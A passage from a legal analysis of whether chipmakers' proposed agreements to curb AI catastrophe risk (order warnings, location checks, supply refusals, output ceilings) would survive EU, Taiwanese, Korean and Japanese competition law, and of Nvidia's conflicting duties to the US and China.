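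The first condition dates from 1957 and seems to have been written with more productive factories in mind, but the Commission has also counted wider benefits. In a decision published in 2000, it let nearly all of Europe's washing-machine makers agree to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. It estimated that the benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost of the better machines. The sustainability chapter of the guidelines calls such gains collective benefits and gives cleaner air as an example. A lower risk of catastrophe would probably count in principle, because, as with cleaner air, the seller's price leaves out a harm to other people. However, the chip firms lack an advantage that the washing-machine makers had. Washing-machine buyers could still get a better model, while the ceiling would leave some buyers with nothing in place of the accelerator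 they wanted.

"Consumers" in the second condition means all users of the product, including businesses. The guidelines allow collective benefits to count if the people harmed by the restriction largely overlap with the people who benefit from it. Everyone would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, so the overlap is complete. Only the users' share of the benefit counts, and it must make up for the harm they suffer. Not every buyer has to gain. In *Asnef-Equifax*, some borrowers would lose access to credit because of the credit register, but the Court of Justice held that the test was the effect on consumers as a whole.

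The size of the benefit is much harder to establish. Suppose, for illustration, that the ceiling costs European users €10 billion a year in higher prices, and that a catastrophe would destroy one year of the EU's economic output, about €18 trillion. The ceiling would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of a catastrophe by about one in 1,800. If only 60% of Europeans used the affected AI services, the firms could count only that part of the benefit, so the ceiling would have to lower the chance by about one in 1,100.

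If the disaster is human extinction, the break-even chance becomes so small that almost any restriction would pass. That makes the test suspiciously easy, so judges would probably concentrate on likelihood. In *GlaxoSmithKline* (2009), the Court of Justice accepted that a benefit may lie in the future if it is sufficiently likely. The firms could answer that the benefit is the lower risk itself, just as a sprinkler system is worth having in a building that never burns down. This is a good argument, but they would still have to prove that the ceiling lowers the risk. They would need evidence on how far a shortage of accelerators slows dangerous work and how many replacement chips Huawei would sell, and nobody has tested either.

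A government would have less to prove than the companies. The EU's precautionary principle lets public authorities act before the science is settled, and in 2002 the General Court relied on it to uphold a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. Companies defending a private agreement have no clear right to invoke the principle. The same evidence might therefore be enough to justify a regulation capping accelerators but not a private agreement to cap them.

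On the third condition, the firms could make a strong argument that they need to act together. The guidelines accept that this may be necessary when whichever company moved first would lose customers to the rest, and TSMC cannot turn away orders without helping Samsung's foundry. But the firms must also show that nothing milder would work, and the warnings and the location check are both milder than the ceiling. For the refusal to supply, a court would ask what a private evaluation adds to the AI Act. Since August 2025, the act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to do adversarial testing, reduce those risks and report serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). The firms could reply that the act does not cover a developer who never offers a model in Europe, even though that developer's chips come from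 the same factories.

The refusal could also meet the fourth condition, since suppliers would still compete for every buyer who accepted the evaluation. Under the guidelines, even an agreement covering a whole industry can pass if the firms still compete vigorously on price or another important aspect. The ceiling would leave suppliers little to compete over, because it fixes the total and someone has to divide it. The ceiling therefore probably fails at least two of the four conditions, while a redrafted refusal has an arguable case on all of them.

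Under the sustainability chapter, an agreement between firms also falls outside Article 101 if its only aim is to comply with precise requirements in a binding international treaty, even one that a state has not enforced. This could help the chip firms more than the rest of this argument. If governments signed something like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which sets precise limits on training, the firms could argue by analogy that they were only carrying it out. No such treaty exists at present.

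### The treaty's security exception

Some of the risks in the Schiff-Banks bill are matters of national security. Article 346 of the EU treaty lets a member state take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, if they are connected with the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material. Only governments can invoke this exception, so ASML could not use it for a promise of its own.

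The Netherlands would also struggle to invoke it. The EU's list of the military products the article covers dates from 1958, and the article does not allow measures that harm competition in goods without a specifically military purpose. Accelerators and lithography machines are mostly civilian goods. Another part of the article may be more useful because it lets a government withhold information when disclosure would harm its essential security interests. If a Dutch intelligence agency had prompted a warning about a buyer, the Dutch government could refuse to explain the warning. The government can already restrict ASML's sales more simply through export licensing.

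### Whom the firms could ask

The washing-machine makers notified their agreement to the Commission and received an individual exemption. Regulation 1/2003, the EU's procedural law for competition cases, ended that system on 1 May 2004. Dario Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver in September 2026. Constantin (2026) then wrote in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe "has nobody to ask" for one, and that the only soft safe harbour created for competitors' standards since 2004 covers sustainability.

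As Constantin says, no European official can grant a binding exemption on request. But an agreement that meets the four conditions does not need one, because since 2004 such agreements have been valid without a prior decision. The safe harbour in the guidelines' chapter on standards is unrelated to sustainability. Firms can also request a guidance letter, the EU's version of a comfort letter, from the European Commission before they put an agreement into effect, under the *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022).

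The Commission considers a request only if the question is new and a public answer would be useful. To judge usefulness, it may look at the economic importance of the goods, the size of the investments, how widely others might use the same arrangement, and whether the aim matches its own priorities or the EU's interests. The chip firms could mention that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in September that the EU would bring AI labs together to discuss how authorities can help them pace development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*). Officials might answer that competition makes AI safer, which is the view of the EU's competition chief in Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

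The ceiling would probably fail the requirement that the question be new, since limits on output are among the oldest and clearest restrictions in EU law. Warnings and location checks for AI chips are much more likely to qualify. The firms would need advanced plans, because the Commission does not answer hypothetical questions. Even a qualifying request gives no right to an answer. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The revised informal guidance regime brings little to the table if any* (2022) criticizes the fact that meeting the criteria only allows a firm to apply.

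Asking for a letter also carries risks. The Commission may share the request with national authorities, and it can use the information to open a case against the firms, even if they withdraw the request. It will normally refuse to consider an agreement already before a national court or authority, so a hostile buyer might prevent a letter by suing first. The firms can reduce these risks by talking to officials informally and in confidence before submitting the request. A sensible coalition would use that conversation to discuss the warnings and the location check, and would leave the ceiling out of the plan.

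The Commission issued its first two letters under the notice on 9 July 2025, nearly three years after adopting it, according to Arnold & Porter's *First Informal Guidance Letters on Sustainability-Related Agreements* (2025). In one, it approved joint purchasing and common technical standards for port equipment to cut carbon emissions. In the other, it let carmakers negotiate together for licences to patents that connected cars must use. According to Steptoe's *Guidance in uncharted territory*, the Commission concluded that under strict conditions the carmakers' group would not be a buyers' cartel.

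The letters are encouraging for the milder half of the sample agreement, the open location standard. Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement* (2025) notes that both projects are open and voluntary, and that both concern buying or negotiating with suppliers. The location standard could be designed similarly. This encouragement does not extend to the refusal to supply, because the firms would be using their position against a customer who had not agreed to anything.

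The firms could also approach national competition authorities. Noerr's *Update on licensing negotiation groups* (2025) reports that the German Federal Cartel Office said in June 2024 that it would tolerate the carmakers' group, whose members were BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Thyssenkrupp. The Commission's letter followed about a year later. ASML could try the same approach with the Dutch authority. Such a statement has limited legal weight, because the Court of Justice held in a 2011 Polish telecoms case that a national authority can only say it sees no reason to act, and cannot declare conduct compatible with the EU rules.

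The Commission can go further and find by formal decision, under Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, either because the agreement does not restrict competition or because it meets the four conditions. National courts may not rule against a Commission decision, so this would give the firms most of what they want from a waiver. But the firms cannot apply for one, because the Commission has to act on its own initiative, in exceptional cases and in the public interest. According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *European Commission changes its policy on providing guidance* (2022), it had apparently never done so by 2022. An agreement to reduce the risk of catastrophe would be a reasonable first case. AMD or a disappointed buyer could ask the General Court to annul the decision, which would at least produce a judgment on whether reducing that risk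 counts as a benefit under Article 101(3).

A reform could make Article 10 easier to use. The Commission opened a consultation on one in July 2025, and MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to publish a proposal in the third quarter of 2026 and seek member states' agreement from 2027. In mid-September the Commission's competition newsroom showed no proposal yet. The European Commission (2025) says the revision would have the same legal basis as the present regulation, Article 103 of the treaty. That article allows new procedures and detailed rules for applying Article 101(3), but it does not allow the EU to repeal the ban for AI firms in the way Congress can suspend the Sherman Act. Chip firms that want to sign in the next year or so will have to work with the current regulation.

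### What a letter leaves open, and what ASML could lose

A guidance letter mainly protects the firms from fines by the Commission. Under the notice, the Commission will in principle not fine a firm for relying on a letter in good faith, provided the firm described the facts accurately and they have not materially changed. The Commission can still investigate the agreement later, and it can withdraw the letter. National authorities and courts may take a letter into account but do not have to follow it.

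Relying on anyone else's assurance is even riskier. In *Schenker* (2013), Austrian freight companies had fixed prices after their lawyers told them the arrangement was legal and an Austrian court approved it under national law. The Court of Justice held that neither the legal advice nor a national authority's approval excused them from a fine under EU law.

Article 101 also makes a prohibited agreement void. If Samsung promised to respect the ceiling and then exceeded it, TSMC could not enforce the promise in a European court. The coalition would have to rely on every member complying voluntarily.

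ASML had net sales of €32.7 billion in 2025, so the 10% limit on EU fines would be about €3.3 billion, roughly a third of that year's net profit of €9.6 billion. The actual fine would probably be lower. The Commission starts with up to 30% of the firm's yearly European sales of the products concerned, multiplies that by the years of infringement, and for a cartel adds 15–25% of one year's sales. If ASML had €1 billion of relevant European sales and the Commission used 20% for both percentages, three years of the ceiling would give a starting fine of €800 million. ASML would argue for much less, because it sells most of its machines in Asia and none of them is an accelerator. AC-Treuhand, which had no sales in the cartel's market, was fined €348,000.

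Damages have no such limit. EU law presumes that a cartel between competitors causes harm, so customers have to prove only the amount unless the defendants show that the cartel caused no harm. Customers of firms outside the agreement may be able to sue as well. In *Kone* (2014), the Austrian railways had bought lifts from a company that did not belong to a lift cartel but could charge more because of it. The Court of Justice held that national law must allow a claim against the cartel's members. Buyers of AMD's accelerators could use the same argument if Nvidia's ceiling let AMD raise its prices.

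The members of a cartel are also jointly liable, so a claimant can generally collect the whole loss from any one of them. If the ceiling cost European users €10 billion a year, a court could order ASML to pay all of it, and ASML would then have to recover the other firms' shares from them. One year's damages would be about three times the largest fine the Commission could impose on ASML, and slightly more than the company's 2025 profit.

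## How Taiwanese, Korean and Japanese law would treat the agreement

TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Tokyo Electron would each have to satisfy their home competition authority as well as the European Commission. Taiwan and South Korea let firms apply for permission before they act, which the EU stopped doing in 2004. But the grounds for permission are industrial policy aims, such as surviving a recession or importing grain more cheaply, and do not include safety. Japan abolished its general procedure for granting such permission in 1999, but its courts have accepted that a good purpose can occasionally make a restriction on competition lawful.

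### Taiwan

Taiwan's Fair Trade Act prohibits "concerted action". TIPLO's *Fair Trade Act of 2017* (2017), which reproduces the Taiwan Fair Trade Commission's English text, defines this as competitors jointly determining a price, quantity, technology, product, facility, customer or territory in a way that affects how the market works. Their understanding does not have to be binding, and the commission may presume that one exists from market conditions and whether the firms' behaviour makes economic sense. This text is still current, since Chambers and Partners' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) dates the last amendment to June 2017.

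The ban covers only firms that compete at the same stage of production or sale, as the Taiwanese law firm Lee and Li points out. It applies to a promise between TSMC and Samsung, which both run foundries, but not to one between TSMC and its customer Nvidia or its supplier ASML. Two other rules could apply to those promises. Article 20 prohibits a firm from getting another firm to stop doing business with a particular company in order to harm that company. Article 9 prohibits abuse by a "monopolistic enterprise", and TSMC is an obvious candidate because it has well over half of the world's foundry revenue.

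The commission can approve a concerted action if it fits one of eight grounds:

1. Common specifications or models that reduce costs, improve quality or increase efficiency.
2. Joint research and development for similar purposes.
3. Specialisation, with each firm developing a separate area.
4. Agreements solely about competition in foreign markets, to secure or promote exports.
5. Joint importing, to strengthen trade.
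6. Joint limits on output, sales, equipment or prices when a downturn has left an industry struggling or overproducing.
7. Joint action to make small and medium-sized firms more efficient or competitive.
8. Joint action required for industrial development, technological innovation or efficiency.

The action must also benefit the economy as a whole and serve the public interest. A lower risk of catastrophe could count towards that requirement, but the firms would first need an industrial reason that fits the list.

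The commission has three months to decide and can extend the period once. It may attach conditions, and it must publish what it approves. An approval lasts at most five years, as does each renewal. The commission can revoke it if economic conditions change or the firms do more than it allowed. While an approval is in force, the firms are not breaking the ban, so their customers cannot claim damages in Taiwan for a breach of it, which is much more protection than a guidance letter from the European Commission offers.

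Firms rarely use the procedure. Global Legal Group's *Taiwan* (2019) counts seven applications in 2017, of which the commission approved three, all for joint importing. The Taiwan Fair Trade Commission's *Case Statistics on Approvals of Concerted Action* lists nine approvals in force at the end of June 2025. Seven let companies share ships for grain, soybeans or government supplies, and the largest covered 36 wheat importers. One of the other two let six ferry operators share timetables and tickets on the route to Little Liuqiu island, and the other let 27 financial institutions run a joint credit card business.

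Warnings about suspicious orders (term A) should not need approval. If TSMC warns Samsung about a buyer and each company decides alone whether to sell, they have not jointly determined anything. But if both refused to sell to the buyer the next day, the commission might presume an understanding, so each company should keep a record of its own reasons for its decision.

The firms would be wise to apply for approval of the common location check (term B), because TSMC and Samsung would jointly determine a product by promising to make only chips with the feature. The ground for common specifications fits best. The firms could argue that a chip able to prove its location is a better product, or that it makes export checks cheaper. The Taiwan Fair Trade Commission seems to read this ground broadly, since it used it for the ferry tickets and the credit cards, neither of which has much to do with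 product design. Rivals could also join later. *Directions on Filings for Approval or Extension of Concerted Actions* allows new participants, but the original applicant must submit three years of figures on prices, production and sales for them.

The refusal to supply (term C) would have to rely on the ground for industrial development, which Lee and Li treat as a catch-all. The firms could argue that an AI disaster would ruin the chip industry, so preventing one is necessary for its development. The commission seems unlikely to accept this from foundries when the government could impose an evaluation itself.

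Even with approval, TSMC would be exposed to the rule against abuse. In 2017 the commission used that rule to fine Qualcomm, an American chip designer, NT$23.4 billion for refusing to license its patents to rival chipmakers and refusing to sell chips to phone makers without a licence. Qualcomm settled a year later, and the commission kept only about NT$2.7 billion of the fine. TSMC's motive would look better, because Qualcomm was protecting its royalties while TSMC would be giving up a sale. Taiwanese law also may not apply when the refused buyer is foreign, as in the Frankfurt example.

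No ground fits the ceiling on output (term D). The only one that mentions limits on output is for industries in a slump, and advanced chipmaking is not in one. The export ground looks more promising because most accelerators leave Taiwan, but a ceiling would reduce exports. It would also affect server makers that buy accelerators in Taiwan, so the agreement would not concern only foreign markets.

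The usual maximum for a first fine is NT$50 million, or roughly $1.6 million. For serious concerted action or abuse, the commission can instead fine the firm up to 10% of its total sales in the previous year, the same percentage as in the EU. Managers risk up to three years in prison, but only if the firm ignores an order to stop or later repeats the conduct. A court can award customers up to three times their proven loss if the breach was intentional, and a firm that had signed a contract would find it hard to deny intent.

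Taiwan's legislature could solve most of these problems with a separate statute. Under Article 46, the Fair Trade Act takes priority over other laws on competition only where they conflict with its purposes, as the commission explains in a paper for the OECD on its role in industrial policy. Those purposes include economic stability and prosperity, so a law on AI safety could be compatible with them, though the drafters should state expressly that it overrides the ban. An order to TSMC alone, such as the chip export curbs that Taiwan is planning, would not need to override the ban because it involves no agreement between competitors.

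### South Korea

Samsung and SK Hynix compete with each other in memory chips, so the Korean ban applies to them more directly than the Taiwanese ban applies to TSMC. Article 40 of the *Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act* prohibits agreements that "unfairly" restrict competition and lists nine kinds. The ceiling corresponds to limits on production, the refusal to supply to limits on whom a firm may deal with, and the location check to limits on the standards of goods. The list also includes restricting competition by exchanging information such as prices and production volumes.

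That last clause has applied only since the end of 2021, and the Korea Fair Trade Commission has begun to use it. Yang (2026), in *FTC chief introduces plan to lift cap on cartel whistleblower rewards*, reported that the commission's chairman, Ju Byung-ki, told an OECD meeting in June about penalties in one such case involving loan-to-value ratios, which determine how much a bank will lend against a property.

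The commission may also presume a cartel when firms have exchanged the information they would need to run one. If Samsung and SK Hynix compared order quantities and then both cut output, they would have to prove that they had not agreed to the cuts. This is another reason to send the warnings through an independent body that removes the quantities from them.

The word "unfairly" gives the firms some room to argue about safety. In 2009 the Korean Supreme Court considered a case against container haulage companies that had agreed on freight rates after a truck drivers' strike. The government had wanted the companies to charge more so that they could pay the drivers better. The judges sent the case back because the lower court had not properly weighed benefits such as better pay for drivers against the harm to competition. An American court would have refused to consider most such benefits.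 But the haulage companies could point to a dispute that the government was trying to settle, and the chip firms would need similar evidence of official support.

#### Permission from the commission or from a statute

The Korea Fair Trade Commission can authorise an agreement for four purposes: restructuring an industry in recession, research and technical development, rationalising the terms of trade, and making small and medium-sized firms more competitive. The act sets no fixed duration and leaves the detailed conditions to a presidential decree.

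Authorisations are very rare. In 2010, in one of the few modern examples, the commission let makers of ready-mixed concrete share quality control and research but not sell jointly. By the same reasoning, Samsung and SK Hynix could get permission to help develop the location check, but probably not to promise each other to supply only chips with the feature. That promise would have to be lawful without an authorisation, and it might be, because a cheap feature that any manufacturer can use hardly restricts competition. The refusal and the ceiling fit none of the four purposes.

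Article 116 also exempts "any legitimate act" that a firm does in accordance with another statute. The Korean Supreme Court has long read this narrowly. The other statute must specifically allow an exception to free competition, and the firms may do only what is necessary within it.

Firms can easily fall outside such an exception, as a shipping dispute in South Korea shows. The country's Shipping Act lets shipping lines agree on freight rates if they consult their customers and report the agreement to the government. In 2022 the Korea Fair Trade Commission fined 23 lines about 96 billion won over rates between South Korea and Southeast Asia because, in its view, they had not followed this procedure. A lower court ruled that the commission had no power over such agreements, but in April 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that it did.

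No existing Korean statute seems to exempt the chip firms. Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to manage risks, but it does not authorise chipmakers to agree on customers or output. If a ministry wanted to propose a law that did, Article 120 would require it to consult the commission first.

In Korea, an informal request from a minister, with no basis in statute, does not make a cartel lawful, although it can reduce the fine. Such requests are usually called "administrative guidance", and the Korean law firm Shin & Kim lists separate Korea Fair Trade Commission guidelines on cartels that follow them.

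#### Refusing alone, and the cost of refusing together

Samsung and SK Hynix would be safer if each adopted its own policy on unsafe buyers. The rules on dominant firms could still apply to both, because Korean law presumes dominance when up to three firms hold 75% of a market. But the case law on refusals to sell is fairly favourable. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled for the steelmaker POSCO, which had refused to sell steel coil to a new competitor. The court required proof that the company meant to maintain or strengthen its monopoly and that the refusal was likely to harm competition. A memory maker with a published safety policy should be able to rebut the claim about intent. If it refused under an agreement with its main rival, Article 40 would apply instead.

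South Korean law, as amended to January 2025, caps cartel fines at 20% of the sales concerned. At the end of that year, the government announced that it wanted to raise the cap to 30%. At the rate Bernstein estimated for the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix sells about $30 billion of high-bandwidth memory a year. Most of it goes abroad, and the commission normally looks at sales that affect South Korea. If a tenth of the revenue counted, each year of the agreement would expose the company to a fine of up to $600 million, or $900 million under the higher cap.

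Individuals can go to prison for up to three years, even for a first offence. Prosecutors can act only if the commission files a criminal charge, but it must file one when a violation is obviously serious and substantially hinders competition. Customers of a cartel can claim up to three times their losses. If the exact loss is too hard to prove, a judge may set a reasonable amount.

### Japan

Japan's ban refers expressly to the public interest. The Antimonopoly Act, formally the *Act on Prohibition of Private Monopolization and Maintenance of Fair Trade* (Japanese Law Translation, 1947), prohibits any "unreasonable restraint of trade". Firms commit one when they restrict each other's business, for example by fixing prices or limiting production, technology or customers, and this substantially restrains competition "contrary to the public interest".

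The Supreme Court explained those words in 1984, in a criminal case against oil companies that had agreed on a series of price rises in 1973. It held that a cartel is normally contrary to the public interest simply because it damages free competition, and rejected the companies' argument that a cartel is illegal only if it also harms the public more widely.

The judges accepted that an agreement that formally breaks the ban may still be lawful if its benefits outweigh the damage to competition, so that it does not really conflict with the act's ultimate purpose of protecting consumers and developing the economy in a democratic and wholesome way. They added that firms may also be acting lawfully when they cooperate with proper government guidance on prices. The oil companies had gone beyond the guidance, and the court upheld most of the convictions.

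A related prosecution is a closer parallel to the ceiling on accelerators. The oil industry's association had divided refining volumes among its members with the trade ministry's encouragement. In 1980 the Tokyo High Court held the quotas illegal but acquitted the defendants, because they had honestly believed that the ministry's involvement made the quotas lawful. Chip firms with competent lawyers could not claim the same belief today.

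The court case most like the refusal to supply involved a Japanese association of toy air-gun makers. The association set a limit on the power of its members' guns, then pressed wholesalers and shops not to stock an outsider's guns that exceeded the limit. In 1997 the Tokyo District Court accepted that safety was a legitimate aim and that the limit was reasonable. But it found the boycott unlawful and awarded the outsider damages, because many members were selling guns above the limit themselves and the association had done little about it.

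This ruling is better for the chip firms than the European case law, because the court was willing to consider whether private companies could enforce a safety standard by boycott. It also supports the change to term C that would help under EU law, which is requiring the two AI developers to pass the evaluation as well. The suppliers would need to cut them off if they failed. The evaluation would also need to be reasonable, which is harder to show for AI than for an air gun, whose power anyone can measure.

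#### Tokyo Electron and the materials firms

None of the other parties makes coating machines, so Tokyo Electron would not be agreeing with a competitor in its main business. Japanese courts have generally applied the concept of unreasonable restraint of trade only to competitors, at least in substance. But if the coalition added Shin-Etsu and Sumco, which compete in wafers, or JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, which compete in light-sensitive film, a shared limit on sales to chipmakers would be an ordinary cartel between Japanese firms.

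Tokyo Electron would still have to consider Article 6, which prohibits firms from entering into an international agreement containing an unreasonable restraint of trade or an unfair trade practice. The article does not expressly require the Japanese firm to be one of the competitors. Tokyo Electron might therefore break it by signing a contract in which Samsung and TSMC limit each other's output, though this reading is untested. In 1972 the Japan Fair Trade Commission used the article to order Japanese fibre makers to withdraw from market-sharing agreements with European producers. It took no action against the European producers, so in a similar case it might act against Tokyo Electron alone.

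#### Asking the Japanese authority first

Any of these firms could use the Japan Fair Trade Commission's prior consultation procedure. A firm describes a specific plan, and the commission normally replies in writing within 30 days and publishes the answer. If the reply is favourable and the firm's description was accurate, the commission does not act against the plan. The reply does not bind courts, so it works much like a comfort letter.

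The commission has cleared some surprising agreements this way, including a 2007 plan by shops in one city to charge five yen for each plastic bag. The plan fixed a price, but the shops did not compete on bags and aimed to reduce waste. Chip suppliers do compete on accelerators, so the commission's answer offers little help with the ceiling.

The commission turned this approach into general rules in its 2023 guidelines on green cooperation, which it has since revised. Cooperation that does not affect competition is lawful, and an agreement that only restricts competition, such as a limit on output, is normally illegal even if the firms have an environmental aim. For other cooperation, the commission considers whether the aim is legitimate and the method reasonable.

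The Japan Fair Trade Commission has since applied the same thinking to national security. Its *Casebook on Economic Security and the Antimonopoly Act* (2025) gives its views on 15 hypothetical cases from two ministries. In one, makers of electronic devices and advanced materials discuss which technologies they should keep from leaking abroad. The commission generally sees no problem if they discuss only types of technology and their uses. But if they agree on the content or level of their technology in a way that harms competition, they could be forming a cartel.

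Warnings about suspicious orders are more sensitive than this discussion because they name customers. Japan's note in the OECD's *National Security Considerations in Competition Enforcement* (2026) treats customers as an important means of competition, along with prices, quantities and equipment. Firms may usually exchange such information if a joint project reasonably needs it and only the staff on that project see it. The warnings could meet this test if they went to a small compliance team with no role in sales. Mondaq's *Japan Competition Law Update* reports that the commission recently sent warning letters to hotel operators for improper exchanges, so the firms should take the test seriously.

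The location check also has some official support. The Japan Fair Trade Commission's statement of its basic approach, *経済安全保障に関連した事業者の取組における独占禁止法上の基本的な考え方* (2025), lists voluntary standards for public purposes such as safety among the main types of joint activity. The casebook's assessments of joint activity depend on the plan's effect on competition, the firms' market share and whether the firms make participation compulsory. The chip firms have very large shares and would bind themselves to fit the feature, so they should ask for a consultation rather than rely on the general statement.

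Under the casebook, manufacturers may also ration their products among customers according to a ministry's plan if a shock disrupts supplies of a critical raw material as badly as the 2011 earthquake did. They must stop as soon as the severe shortage ends. The chip firms could not use this reasoning to justify the ceiling because they would be causing the shortage themselves.

#### Exemption by special statute, and the penalties

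Japan's parliament, the Diet, can exempt an agreement that the commission would not clear. It used to do so freely, and more than 1,000 exempt cartels were operating in the mid-1960s. Parliament abolished most of the exemptions in the late 1990s, including the one for industries in recession, but it still creates new ones. A 2020 law, due to expire after ten years, allows regional banks to merge and local bus companies to coordinate their services, with the responsible minister's approval and a role for the commission. A statute for AI chips could copy that design, but it would be much more controversial because most of the affected customers would be abroad.

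Without an exemption, each member of a cartel that affects prices must pay a surcharge of 10% of its sales of the goods concerned, for up to ten years of the violation. A wafer maker with ¥100 billion of relevant sales a year would owe ¥30 billion after three years. The commission "must" impose the surcharge when the conditions are met, so it cannot waive it even if the firms meant well. Tokyo Electron might owe little or nothing for a ceiling on accelerators, since it does not sell accelerators. Its managers could still be prosecuted if they took part in the offence, and imprisoned for up to five years.

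The penalty for refusing to supply depends on how the commission classifies the refusal. A joint refusal by competitors "without justifiable grounds" is an unfair trade practice, for which the commission normally orders the firms to stop but imposes no surcharge for a first offence. If the refusal substantially restrained competition in the whole market, the commission could treat it as an unreasonable restraint of trade and impose the full surcharge.

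### AI safety and the four laws compared

None of the three authorities is known to have said in 2025 or 2026 how it would treat an agreement on AI safety. Japan's guidance on economic security comes closest, but it deals with supply disruptions, foreign takeovers and technology leaks. *National Security Considerations in Competition Enforcement*, an OECD background paper published in June 2026, separates security concerns that an authority can express as effects on competition from those outside its remit. This distinction helps explain why AI safety would be harder to deal with. Competition officials know how to measure the higher prices and lower output caused by a shortage of raw materials, but they have no comparable method for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

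Japan is probably the best place to ask first, because a consultation there is quick and produces a public answer. The firms could then attach that answer to an application in Taiwan for the location check. Neither authority has to follow the other, but a favourable reply would show that one government had examined the plan and did not consider it a cartel.

The table compares the prospects of each term if the legislatures pass no new exemption. Assessments marked "case" rest mainly on a court decision about similar conduct, and those marked "inference" rest on statutes, guidance or past approvals. None of the cases concerned AI chips.

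| Term | European Union | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: warnings about suspicious orders | Good if an independent body filters them (case) | Good, without approval (inference) | Good if they omit prices and quantities (inference) | Good if sales staff do not see them (inference) |
| B: common location check | Good if rivals can take part (inference) | Good with approval (inference) | Fair; permission likely only for joint research (inference) | Good after consultation (inference) |
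| C: refusal to supply | Poor as drafted, better with a neutral evaluator (case) | Poor (inference) | Poor if rivals agree on it (inference); better if each firm decides alone (case) | Poor as drafted, fair if the parties pass the same evaluation (case) |
| D: ceiling on output | Very poor (case) | Very poor (inference) | Very poor (inference) | Very poor (case) |

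## When governments impose conflicting duties

A chip firm could satisfy the competition authorities in Brussels, Taipei, Seoul and Tokyo and still face action from China's regulator for withholding chips from Chinese buyers. This has already happened to Nvidia. In 2020 it promised the Chinese regulator that it would keep supplying Chinese customers, but from 2022 the US government restricted what it could sell them. The regulator has provisionally found Nvidia in breach, though Nvidia says it was obeying American law.

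### Three kinds of conflict

One government may permit what another forbids. By May 2026 the United States had cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 accelerator to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not approved the imports (MLex 2026). Nvidia could obey both governments by not shipping the chips. A US exemption for the sample agreement would create the same kind of conflict with EU law, and the firms could avoid it by not signing.

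A true conflict arises when one government requires what another forbids. If China holds Nvidia to a promise to supply a chip that the United States refuses to license for export, Nvidia has to break one country's rules.

Two governments may also make incompatible demands of the same product. US export rules limit the processing performance and memory bandwidth of chips for China, among other measures. A Chinese government plan endorses standards for accelerators in new and renovated data centres, covering how much computing they do per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth. In its quarterly report of May 2026, Nvidia warned that China could apply the plan in a way that effectively prevents the company from designing a chip that meets the standards. A chip that complies with the US limits might then be too inefficient for the Chinese ones.

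Nvidia could still escape that conflict by leaving the Chinese market, since neither government would be ordering it to sell anything. A duty to supply removes this option, and Nvidia accepted such a duty when it bought Mellanox.

### Nvidia's promise to China

In March 2019 Nvidia announced it would pay $6.9 billion for Mellanox, an Israeli company whose networking equipment lets thousands of processors work together. The deal needed approval from China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation. According to *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020), the law firm Akin Gump's account of the decision, the regulator put Nvidia's share of the Chinese accelerator market at 95–100% and Mellanox's share of one type of network equipment there at 80–85%. The two companies did not compete, but the regulator feared that they would use their strength in one product to sell the other.

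China's competition regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in April 2020 on seven conditions. Nvidia had to supply Chinese customers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, keep its products compatible with rivals' products, and not force customers to buy accelerators and network equipment together. It also had to let customers stockpile products for up to a year. The law firm Akin Gump thought the regulator had included the stockpiling condition partly because it expected the United States to tighten its export restrictions. The regulator kept two conditions secret, which it had never done before in a published decision.

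In August 2022, the US government began requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell its A100 and H100 accelerators to China. Nvidia offered slower versions, and the government restricted those in October 2023. In April 2025, it extended the licensing requirement to the H20, another chip Nvidia had weakened for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

China's regulator opened an investigation into Nvidia in December 2024, a week after Washington announced another round of chip controls. On 15 September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated both the antimonopoly law and the terms of the merger approval. Chan (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *China says Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, according to a preliminary investigation*, that the regulator's statement was one sentence long. The only detailed account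 of its reasoning therefore comes from Nvidia. By that account, the regulator held that Nvidia had discriminated unfairly against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products, which US export controls had required it to do.

The case was still open in early December 2026. Nvidia became eligible in April to ask for an end to the conditions, but they bind it until the regulator formally removes them, according to the Reuters story *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026). On 2 December John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, said Nvidia's general counsel had privately disclosed that the company also promised not to move certain critical technology to the United States. Moolenaar did not say which technology or whether the promise still holds. Reuters could not establish whether the promise was one of the secret conditions.

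The fine could be as much as 10% of Nvidia's revenue from the previous year, according to Caixin Global's *China escalates antitrust scrutiny of Nvidia over Mellanox deal* (2025). Nvidia's worldwide revenue was $81.6 billion in the quarter to April 2026, so a year at that rate would put the maximum at about $33 billion. But in 2015, a Chinese authority fined Qualcomm 8% of its sales in China only. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), and 10% of a year's sales at that rate is just under $1 billion. The regulator could also restrict Nvidia's networking business.

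The preliminary finding is a bad sign for the sample agreement, because if the regulator will not excuse Nvidia for obeying a government, it has even less reason to excuse firms that withhold chips under an agreement of their own. But the finding is based on a specific promise, and TSMC, ASML and Tokyo Electron are not known to have made one like it. SK Hynix made promises about supply when it bought Intel's flash memory business in 2021, but only for storage drives. The timing also suggests that the case is partly a source of leverage in trade talks. The regulator announced its finding while US and Chinese officials were meeting for such talks in Madrid, as Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025) noted, and almost fifteen months later it has not published a final decision.

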